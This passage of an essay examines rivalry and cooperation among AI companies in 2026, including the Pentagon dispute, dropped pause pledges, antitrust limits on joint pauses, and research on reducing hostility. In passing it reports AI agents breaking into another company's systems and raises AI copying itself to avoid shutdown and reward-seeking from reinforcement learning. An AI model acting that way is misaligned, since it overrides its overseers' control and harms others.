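However, all four losers had first won their party's nomination, so their defeats don't show that Republican voters punish candidates who accept help from safety groups. In Alabama, Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques in his primary, which he won before losing to a Democrat in November. Primaries are the better test of what Republican voters will tolerate, and Ricketts won both his primary and the November election. Republicans backed by the industry did no better than those backed by safety groups, so neither side's money did much to protect candidates from defeat.

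The larger risk is that Democrats see less need to compromise. Hashim expects a strong AI law early in 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, and thinks members of Congress will fear Leading the Future less. He may be right that large majorities make a strict bill easier to pass, though he wrote that within a day of the election. But the fate of the climate subsidies suggests that a law with few Republican supporters would be vulnerable after the next change of power.

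The groups that want stricter rules also disagree about what to do with their victory. Public First wants both parties to support AI safety, while the populist groups, according to Gage, want to make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. Guardrails Alliance, however, opposed a Democrat and presented its campaign as targeting both parties, as Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*. Still, if voters come to associate resistance to the AI industry with Democrats, Republican politicians who share their concerns will find it harder to say so. Leading the Future has already said it is preparing for 2028, when a presidential election will give both parties a stronger reason to tell their supporters which side they are on.

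## Cooperation and conflict between AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI gave money to opposing political networks in the 2026 elections. A month after the vote, the two companies published a joint statement about weaknesses they had found in the cryptography that protects the internet. AI companies have both quarrelled and worked together since 2023, so their quarrels can be compared with their joint work. If hostility prevents cooperation, joint work should become rarer after the worst quarrels, and should be rarest between the companies most hostile to each other.

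### What the companies shared

| Date | Joint action | What the companies shared or gave up |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Voluntary commitments to the White House | Promises to test models before release and exchange information about risks |
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit | Money for safety research and, from 2025, information about threats and vulnerabilities |
| Summer 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models | Access with some safeguards off, and consent to publish the results |
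| April 2026 | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI act against model copying | Information about attempts to copy their models |
| 3 December 2026 | Paper on reinforcement learning | Researchers' time and ideas |
| 5 December 2026 | Statement on cryptography | Freedom to publish their findings, and an easier timetable for replacing their own encryption |

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made the 2023 commitments, which were not legally binding. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies that had made such commitments, based on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The average for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was 17 percent. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security publicly, so they may be doing more than their scores reflect.

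Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in the same week as the commitments, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Just Security describes the members' collaboration as limited. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the forum to detect Chinese competitors that trained their own models on the outputs of American ones. This work protected the three companies' market position against shared competitors.

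The 2025 exercise was riskier because each company let a competitor look for faults in its models and publish them. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but thought OpenAI's reasoning models behaved as well as its own or better. All the models were already on sale, so neither company revealed a secret product. A few weeks before the results came out, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its Claude models for allegedly breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

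*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 3 December 2026) had authors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. It presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and receives rewards for success. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. Any competitor can use the result, but it concerns a safety problem that all of them share.

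The cryptography statement came two days later. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the companies had promptly told the US government. Both companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also moved up the replacement of their own vulnerable encryption, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. OpenAI published the same text on its own website with its name first.

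*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) called the joint statement rare. The government played a large part in it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how officials and the companies coordinated to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency wanted the companies to pause their cryptography research. The companies announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

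None of these six actions required a company to withdraw a product or give up customers. They show that rivals can work together on safety, but not whether they would still do so if it were expensive.

### Subpoenas, advertisements and free will

Elon Musk, who owned the competing company xAI, was suing OpenAI over its plan to change its corporate structure. During the case, OpenAI sent subpoenas demanding documents to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. Nathan Calvin of Encode said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home demanding his private messages about SB 53.

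OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. Although asking about funding is normal in a lawsuit, Encode denied that Musk paid for its work, and messages about a state bill had little to do with OpenAI's corporate structure. The founder of another target, the Midas Project, said insurers then refused to cover his group. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". The episode made it riskier for small groups to criticize OpenAI, whatever the company intended, and its rivalry with Musk helps explain why it suspected them.

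In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked advertising in chatbots, shortly after OpenAI announced a trial of it. The advertisements showed an AI adviser interrupting personal conversations with sales pitches. Sam Altman found them funny but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI had promised to keep advertisements separate from ChatGPT's answers. That complaint was about a specific claim that viewers could check, but he then attacked Anthropic's character much more broadly, calling the company "authoritarian" and accusing it of wanting to control what people do with AI.

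The November dispute was about a more serious subject. According to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), some Anthropic employees believed that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this was safe. Their reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars. If a machine reliably prevents more deaths than a person, refusing to let it decide could be irrational or even unethical. Critics answered that many such handovers, each sensible by itself, could leave people with no real control.

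Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said he wanted people to keep their agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball, the analyst who had supported SB 53 and now worked for OpenAI, thought the idea of a handover was common throughout "AI safety circles", but added that not everyone who expected one considered it good.

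The same day, Dario Amodei denied wanting people to "surrender human free will" and called the suggestion absurd. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes his view that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Anthropic also told Mills that it trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei had said in February that people would want to turn some "life-critical" decisions over to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that his denial did not address such remarks. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Someone can support letting a machine fly a plane and still oppose letting it govern. The disagreement is over which decisions to turn over to AI, and phrases like "free will" make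 it look more absolute than it is.

According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him. The companies were therefore not united against Anthropic. Some of the critics also had a practical worry that such talk would feed the public backlash against all AI companies.

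The joint paper came out eight days after this exchange and the cryptography statement ten days after it, so both must have been in preparation while the executives were arguing. OpenAI and Anthropic have had some of the most public quarrels in the industry, yet they appear together in every row of the table above. This suggests that companies can keep cooperating while trading insults, although they might have done more together if they had been friendlier.

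### Rivals and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested the AI companies' solidarity at the end of February 2026. Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, and it wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. It argued that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how a country defends itself, and that the law already limits surveillance. Anthropic replied that AI enables kinds of surveillance the law had not anticipated, and that current models were too unreliable to choose targets alone.

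The Pentagon had an alternative to Anthropic because xAI had already accepted its terms for classified work. If every leading company had insisted on the same two limits as Anthropic, the Pentagon would have had no other leading supplier. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. This label can stop military contractors from using a supplier, and officials had previously reserved it for firms linked to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

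Altman had told his staff the day before that he shared Anthropic's two limits. He said OpenAI's contract protected them, asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms, and opposed the label. Critics thought the contract relied too heavily on existing law, which was the point in dispute. A few days later, Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI revised the wording on surveillance. In a leaked message to employees, Amodei called OpenAI's account "straight up lies". He later apologized for the tone.

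Other people in the industry took more risk to support Anthropic. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to hold to the same limits, and more than 30 filed a court brief backing Anthropic. Microsoft filed one too, though it had an obvious interest because it had invested in Anthropic and built Claude into some of its products.

OpenAI's decision can be explained without hostility, because a large customer had just expelled a competitor and OpenAI would have had a reason to take the business even if Altman and Amodei had been friends. Greater trust might still have helped the companies agree on a common position beforehand. Consumers penalized OpenAI slightly for its decision, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart that weekend.

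There is better evidence that hostility influenced the government. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that in August a federal court in California found a parallel designation, made under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, however, a federal appeals court upheld the main designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that a supplier able to influence its model after delivery is a security risk. That argument would also apply to a supplier the government liked. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

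The government could treat Anthropic as a security risk and still negotiate with it. Four days after the appeals court ruled, Amodei was at the White House with other AI executives for a meeting with Trump, according to a photo caption in Castro's article.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitments

In the same week as the Pentagon's ultimatum, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 it had promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them meet its own published safety standards. The new version dropped that promise, which had applied regardless of what competitors did. It kept a commitment to consider delay if Anthropic was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant, and it added regular public risk reports.

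Anthropic gave three reasons. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had become less interested in regulation. And one company probably could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

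The Center for AI Safety and other critics thought the company was abandoning its pledge to pause just as the pledge became hard to keep. Such a pledge is most valuable when others are racing, because a company that will stop only if everyone else does has promised very little on its own. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought the change showed that methods for assessing and controlling risk were falling behind the models. He also worried that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm.

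Competition is the main cause in each of these accounts, but they differ on whether it excuses the decision. OpenAI had already made its safeguards depend on competitors, saying in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. An earlier version of Anthropic's own policy contained a similar exception.

Hostility could have contributed through the second reason. Officials such as David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of inventing fears to capture regulators, helped make federal rules seem unlikely. But the administration also opposed regulation because it wanted faster growth and a lead over China. There is no public evidence that a less hostile debate would have preserved the promise.

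In a later essay, quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic said it expected to slow down or stop temporarily if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". A player in the two-company game behaves this way when it prefers joint restraint but does not trust its rival. With verification, the companies would not have to trust or think well of each other.

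### The September consensus

Support for a slower pace grew over the summer. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a July statement in which employees of competing companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. On 12 September, the leaders of four rival companies took a similar position within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published an essay that morning calling on companies to pace the development of the most advanced models. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed by lunchtime, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction that evening.

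Musk had spent years fighting Altman in public and in court, and Altman had called Amodei's company authoritarian seven months earlier. They still endorsed the same proposal once circumstances had changed. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a widely reported warning, and members of Congress were demanding action before the elections. The executives may also have hoped to avoid harsher rules. Sacks dared them to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

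The endorsements did not commit anyone to a particular speed. The most concrete proposal was to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to a company's systems. Huamani (2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the access fell short of what Altman had promised (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

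OpenAI also postponed its sale of shares to the public. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do. The delay was potentially a large sacrifice, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for it. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as it had the year before.

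At the end of the month Anthropic announced two steps of its own. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*, citing the company's plans and a Reuters report, describes a delay of at least six weeks in the first stage of training its next model. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wanted a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. The wait he accepted alone was therefore only a fraction of the one he would accept if it bound his competitors too:

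14 ÷ 90 ≈ 16 percent

14 ÷ 60 ≈ 23 percent

Part of the gap may be a bargaining position, or may exist because a law would apply to later, more capable models. Even so, the gap gives a rough idea of how much competition reduces what one company will do by itself.

Some safety advocates thought all of this was too little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wanted a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland disagreed sharply without attacking Amodei's motives, calling Amodei's essay a step in the right direction and commending him for explaining his reasoning.

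### A statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accused the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, of weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for rules that served its own interests. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center's announcement specifically mentioned the pause commitments.

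People from all three camps signed, including Nate Soares, the president of MIRI; Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism; and Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI ethics. Tim Estes, the chairman of Alliance for a Better Future, signed alongside the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. A common opponent had united them, as the threat to state laws had united very different groups in 2025. They could agree that Anthropic was too powerful without agreeing on whether AI development should be faster or slower.

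A few people involved had connections to competitors. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, had advised xAI, and one of xAI's founders signed. These connections give readers a reason to check the charges, but most signatories, such as the mathematician Peter Scholze, did not have them.

Some of the charges are stronger than others. Anthropic did drop the pause commitments, but "quietly" is not a fair description of the February change, which the company announced and discussed with Time. Whether its lobbying was self-serving is harder to establish. In October someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't convinced that it was better than no bill, because it would override so much state law. By the end of November Amodei was arguing that states should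 be free to go further than federal law in most areas, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Specific criticism may have helped change the company's position, but Amodei had also opposed preemption in 2025.

The statement had no obvious financial effect. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, and that Anthropic's share sale raised over $81 billion, the most in history. One day was too short for many investors to reconsider. The shares later fell below their initial price of $83, but AI stocks had been falling generally. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent on the day it announced its waiting period and training delay, so investors did not appear to punish it for those precautions.

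The announcement came 12 days after the statement and addressed the same danger, AI that improves itself. It may have been a response to the critics, but the timing also fits other explanations. Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, and the training delay had already begun in November. More than 100 people had also protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the share sale, and Congress was preparing new bills.

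Nolan (2026) shows in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* how far relations had deteriorated. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it was still trying to get companies to compete on safety. Its president and several employees came from the same community as its critics, so losing their support could eventually affect recruitment, but there are no figures on this yet.

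Whether attacks like this encourage safety depends on how well critics distinguish between companies. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth 10 to a company and real precautions cost 6. A company that takes the precautions and advertises them is left with 4, one that advertises them without taking them gets 10, and one that does neither gets 0. The table shows what happens if critics can impose a loss of 8.

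| Company | No criticism | Criticism only of empty claims | Criticism of everyone who claims to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes precautions and advertises them | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Only advertises | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Does neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A company that faces no criticism benefits most from making empty claims about safety. Taking precautions becomes its best choice when criticism is accurate, but its worst when critics attack every company indiscriminately. So companies that talk about safety should still be scrutinized, but they need to be able to fare better under that scrutiny than companies that say nothing.

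The statement names only Anthropic. The statement's supporters could reply that only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company, and that misleading claims can attract talented people who would otherwise work elsewhere. But the statement doesn't specify what Anthropic would have to do to lose the label, and readers can't tell from the label whether a competitor is any safer. Mowshowitz, who is also very critical of Anthropic, wrote that a company can be both "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". That kind of judgment rewards improvement more than the label does.

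Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a more specific criticism in July 2025, when they faulted xAI for releasing its model Grok 4 without the usual report on safety tests. One called xAI's approach "completely irresponsible". xAI published a report the following month. The criticism may not have been decisive, because xAI had also agreed to follow the safety chapter of a European code of practice, but xAI knew what its critics wanted.

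*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a friendlier form of pressure. Amodei recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says other companies then became much more interested in those practices. Amodei is not a neutral source, and Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits tell Anthropic what it wants to hear. But if Amodei's account is right, competition for staff can spread precautions even between companies that dislike each other.

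### Rivalry, antitrust law and hostility

Cooperation was easiest where it required little sacrifice or protected the companies from a common threat. It mostly failed where restraint would have let a competitor move ahead, as in the Pentagon dispute and the dropped pledge. The September endorsements and the steps that followed are partial exceptions because some required sacrifices, but each company still chose its own limits. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimated that about 40 percent of the stock market depended on expectations about AI. American companies also feared that Chinese ones would continue if they stopped, and these incentives would remain even if executives were polite to each other.

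Antitrust law is a separate obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal regardless of the reasons for it. Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

He uses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk varies. Under their plan, a developer would pause when its model failed a test for dangerous abilities, and the others would stop working on similar models until someone had fixed the problem. The risk would be low if each company decided for itself under public pressure, and much higher if they signed a contract to pause. It would be in between if they all hired the same independent auditor, because one company's failed test would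 still stop its competitors from selling.

A court might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a claim by an engineers' association that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, but a company that relied on this and lost could owe private plaintiffs three times their losses. In an earlier article for Lawfare, he argues that even the perception of legal risk can deter cautious companies from cooperating.

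Antitrust law can't fully explain why AI companies haven't cooperated more. It didn't require OpenAI to accept the Pentagon's contract, or Anthropic to drop a promise it had made alone. Companies can also use the law as a respectable excuse to avoid agreements they don't want. Most of their joint work since 2023 involved testing, research or security, where the law is less of an obstacle, so the record does little to show whether legal risk or commercial interest limited cooperation.

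Hostility may matter most in combination with the law, because distrust pushes companies towards the kind of pause that their lawyers are most likely to forbid. If companies trusted each other, they could slow down informally, each announcing its own decision and expecting the others to follow. Without that trust, they need commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating. Felstead notes that these measures would make a pause effective but would also prove to a court that an illegal agreement exists.

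A law requiring all leading developers to slow down at the same point would remove most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a statute rather than conspiring. Congress could also allow narrow safety agreements and leave companies to negotiate them. If companies could legally agree to a pause and verify it but still refused, the most likely reasons would be profit, fear of China or a belief that the danger was small. If they agreed, that would suggest the lack of a law had been a much bigger obstacle than their insults in 2026.

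## Attempts to reduce hostility and the case for open conflict

Companies that distrust each other need inspections and penalties before they will slow down together, so reducing the distrust might reduce the need for these measures. Most attempts to reduce political hostility have involved American voters, and only one well-documented project has brought together people who disagree about AI risk. Some campaigners think such efforts are misguided because friendlier conversation will not change their opponents' interests.

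### Making partisans like each other

The largest test is the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, reported in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024). The team collected 252 ideas from researchers and campaigners and tested 25 of them on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. Each person received one short online treatment or none. The team then measured dislike of the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of the score came from the person's rating of that party, and half from how much of 50 cents they gave to a stranger who supported it.

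Twenty-three of the 25 treatments reduced dislike. The average reduction was 5.0 points, which would undo about eight years of the recent increase. The table shows the four strongest treatments and three weaker ones.

| Treatment | Change in dislike (points) |
|---|---|
| Video of British people with opposing views who get on well | −10.5 |
| Text saying that most people in both parties are tired of division | −10.2 |
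| Text on the national identity both parties share | −9.2 |
| Videos of people talking about what others miss about them | −9.0 |
| Quiz showing how much the parties agree on policy | −3.4 |
| Text on why nonviolent protest works better than violence | −0.9 (not significant) |
| Text saying one's own party will stay dominant | +0.6 (not significant) |

Likeable people and shared identities reduced hostility more than evidence of agreement did. If the same is true of the AI camps, a joint project may improve relations between safety advocates and ethics critics more than a list of policies they both support would.

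Treatments that reduced partisan dislike also tended to reduce opposition to cooperation between the parties, but they had no consistent effect on support for political violence. A video about the collapse of democracies made people less willing to accept undemocratic practices but raised support for violence by 2.3 points, mainly among the most conservative Republicans. Messages in which party leaders endorsed democratic principles lowered support for violence by about 2 points. This last result gives some support to the safety groups' quick condemnation of the firebombing at Sam Altman's home.

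The effects faded quickly. When Voelkel and colleagues retested ten of the treatments about two weeks later, six still reduced dislike, and the effects were about a third of their original size. Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood were more pessimistic in *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), which pooled 77 treatments from 25 earlier studies. The average effect was 5.4 points, and according to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), three-quarters of it disappeared within a week. Combining or repeating treatments did not help much. Both teams think lasting change would require political leaders and the media to behave differently.

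Conversations can have larger effects. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, people talked with a supporter of the other party about their perfect day. This reversed about two decades of growing dislike, but the effect was gone within three months. *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* reports that a discussion raised sympathy for the other side by 1.2 points on an 11-point scale. The increase was smaller when the two people disagreed. AI camps would usually meet to discuss something they disagree on, so the smaller effect is probably the better guide.

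### Liking without trust

Coordination depends more on trust than on liking. Fetchenhauer, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA*, tested whether the best video from the megastudy increased both trust and liking. Their 1,002 participants played a game in which the first player could keep $2.50 or pass it on. If the first player passed it on, the second player decided whether the first got $3.75 or nothing, and received $2.50 either way.

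People who watched the video liked their political opponents slightly more. The share who left a trusting opponent with nothing fell from 28.5 to 21.9 percent. But the share who trusted an opponent with their money was 58.6 percent with the video and 54.9 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An earlier round with 494 people suggests another approach. Participants expected only 36 percent of opponents to reward their trust, but 66 percent did. Passing the money on pays, on average, if the chance of a reward is above this level:

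2.50 ÷ 3.75 ≈ 0.67

The participants were far too pessimistic about their opponents, although trusting them would in fact have been only a roughly even bet. Correcting that pessimism addresses trust more directly than showing people a friendly video. For AI companies, the equivalent would be evidence of a rival's conduct, such as an outside evaluator's report on whether it has kept its commitments.

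### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to reduce disagreement about AI rather than mutual dislike. Its 2023 project produced the estimates of 20 and 0.12 percent for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking by text and video. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the worried experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

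The worried group's initial estimate was 25 percent and the sceptics' was 0.10 percent. The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group lowered its estimate. The discussions contributed little to that change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention after the release of GPT-4.

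Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. They also agreed on some important questions. Both thought there was about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance of a severe outcome, such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being, within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 percent. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

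The groups also reasoned differently. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

Participants looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but learning the answer was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap. But the sceptics said demonstrations would move them more than theory. Similarly, in the August 2026 focus groups, news of a real break-in persuaded people whom warnings from executives had not.

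The project didn't measure whether participants came to like or trust each other, so it provides little evidence about hostility. In any case, people can support the same rule without agreeing on a probability. One sceptic thought risks of 1 percent and 25 percent were both "too damn high" and so called for the same policy response.

### Coalitions of left and right

Other campaigners have looked for allies who agree on a demand, whatever their reasons. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, which more than 71,000 people have signed. According to the institute's newsletter, the signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and eight Nobel laureates. The signatories supported a ban on superintelligence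 until scientists and the public backed building it, but they did not have to agree on who would enforce the ban or how to judge when its conditions were met.

In March 2026 a group of conservatives, progressives, trade unions and religious organizations issued a more detailed declaration. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that it had 34 principles, on subjects such as human control, concentrated power and corporate accountability. The signatories presented it as resistance to Silicon Valley's reckless use of AI. The Future of Life Institute, which had helped to organize the declaration, published a survey of 1,004 likely voters in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). More than eight in ten supported human oversight, but the survey made people choose between opposing statements, which may have produced clearer majorities than a question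 about a particular law would.

The campaign against superintelligence reached Congress that September, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban it. Sanders had spoken at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington eight days earlier. *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause the development of advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Some of the demand for a ban therefore carried over from the statement to the bill, but both of the bill's leaders were from the left, and *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) presented it as a progressive project. The FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties but was much more modest.

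A common opponent can bring organizations together without making their members like each other. One video in the megastudy presented the super-rich as a common enemy of Democrats and Republicans. It was among the weakest treatments, reducing dislike between the parties by less than 2 points. A coalition whose members still dislike each other can win a vote, but it may not hold together once the opponent is beaten.

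### The case for open conflict

Requiring consensus lets groups that profit from the present rules block changes to them. People who favour open conflict can point to major reforms that would have failed if reformers had waited for their opponents' consent. Republicans in Congress approved the Fourteenth Amendment, which promises equal protection of the laws, without Democratic votes in 1866, and Democrats later passed the Affordable Care Act without Republican votes.

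Naming an opponent can also change behaviour. From 2000, the "truth" campaign told American teenagers that tobacco companies were manipulating them. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the campaign accounted for about 22 percent of the fall in smoking among school students between 1999 and 2002. A general health warning would have left out who was selling cigarettes and how. In politics, too, voters can't hold a company or legislator responsible for blocking a law if campaigners avoid naming them out of politeness.

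The argument against courtesy is much older than today's debate over AI risk. In his 1963 "Letter from Birmingham Jail," Martin Luther King criticized white moderates who were "more devoted to 'order' than to justice" and kept telling Black Americans to wait. The delay harmed Black Americans, not the moderates who recommended patience. A safety advocate could say the same of AI companies that welcome dialogue and joint research while they train larger models and oppose binding rules. An accelerationist could say it of officials who hold another consultation while patients wait for a treatment that AI might help to find. In both cases, people can demand a calmer tone to avoid answering the complaint.

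These are good reasons to confront opponents publicly, but most of them are not reasons to make AI a party issue. King's campaign created a crisis to force negotiations, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 passed the Senate with votes from 27 of its 33 Republicans. The "truth" campaign attacked an industry that had supporters in both parties. Neither case shows that reformers have to call every opponent evil; King told his readers exactly what the city of Birmingham had done.

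### Would a one-party law last?

People who want to keep AI safety out of party politics argue that safety rules must survive a change of government, which the American climate subsidies did not. Companies plan years ahead and may not invest in compliance if they expect the next Congress to repeal the law. Other countries also have less reason to restrain their own companies if American restraint may end at the next election.

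How much a law's durability matters depends on when the danger comes. Suppose a strict law passed by one party provides 10 units of protection a year but lasts only four years, while a weaker law passed by both parties provides 4 units a year and stays in force. After four years, the strict law has provided 40 units and the weaker one 16, but the weaker one catches up after ten years. People should prefer the strict law if they expect a catastrophe soon and the weaker one if they expect the danger to last for decades.

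In the United States, however, people who want a law soonest can't easily rely on one party to pass it, because Trump can veto bills until January 2029. A partisan campaign might still prepare for a law after the next presidential election, but that is a poor plan for anyone who expects disaster before then.

A law can fail without being repealed if governments stop enforcing it. The Fourteenth Amendment has survived every change of power because removing it would take huge majorities. But for decades after the 1870s, federal governments largely let southern states ignore its guarantee of equality. An administration hostile to AI rules could similarly keep the law but leave the inspectors' posts empty.

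### Passing laws quietly

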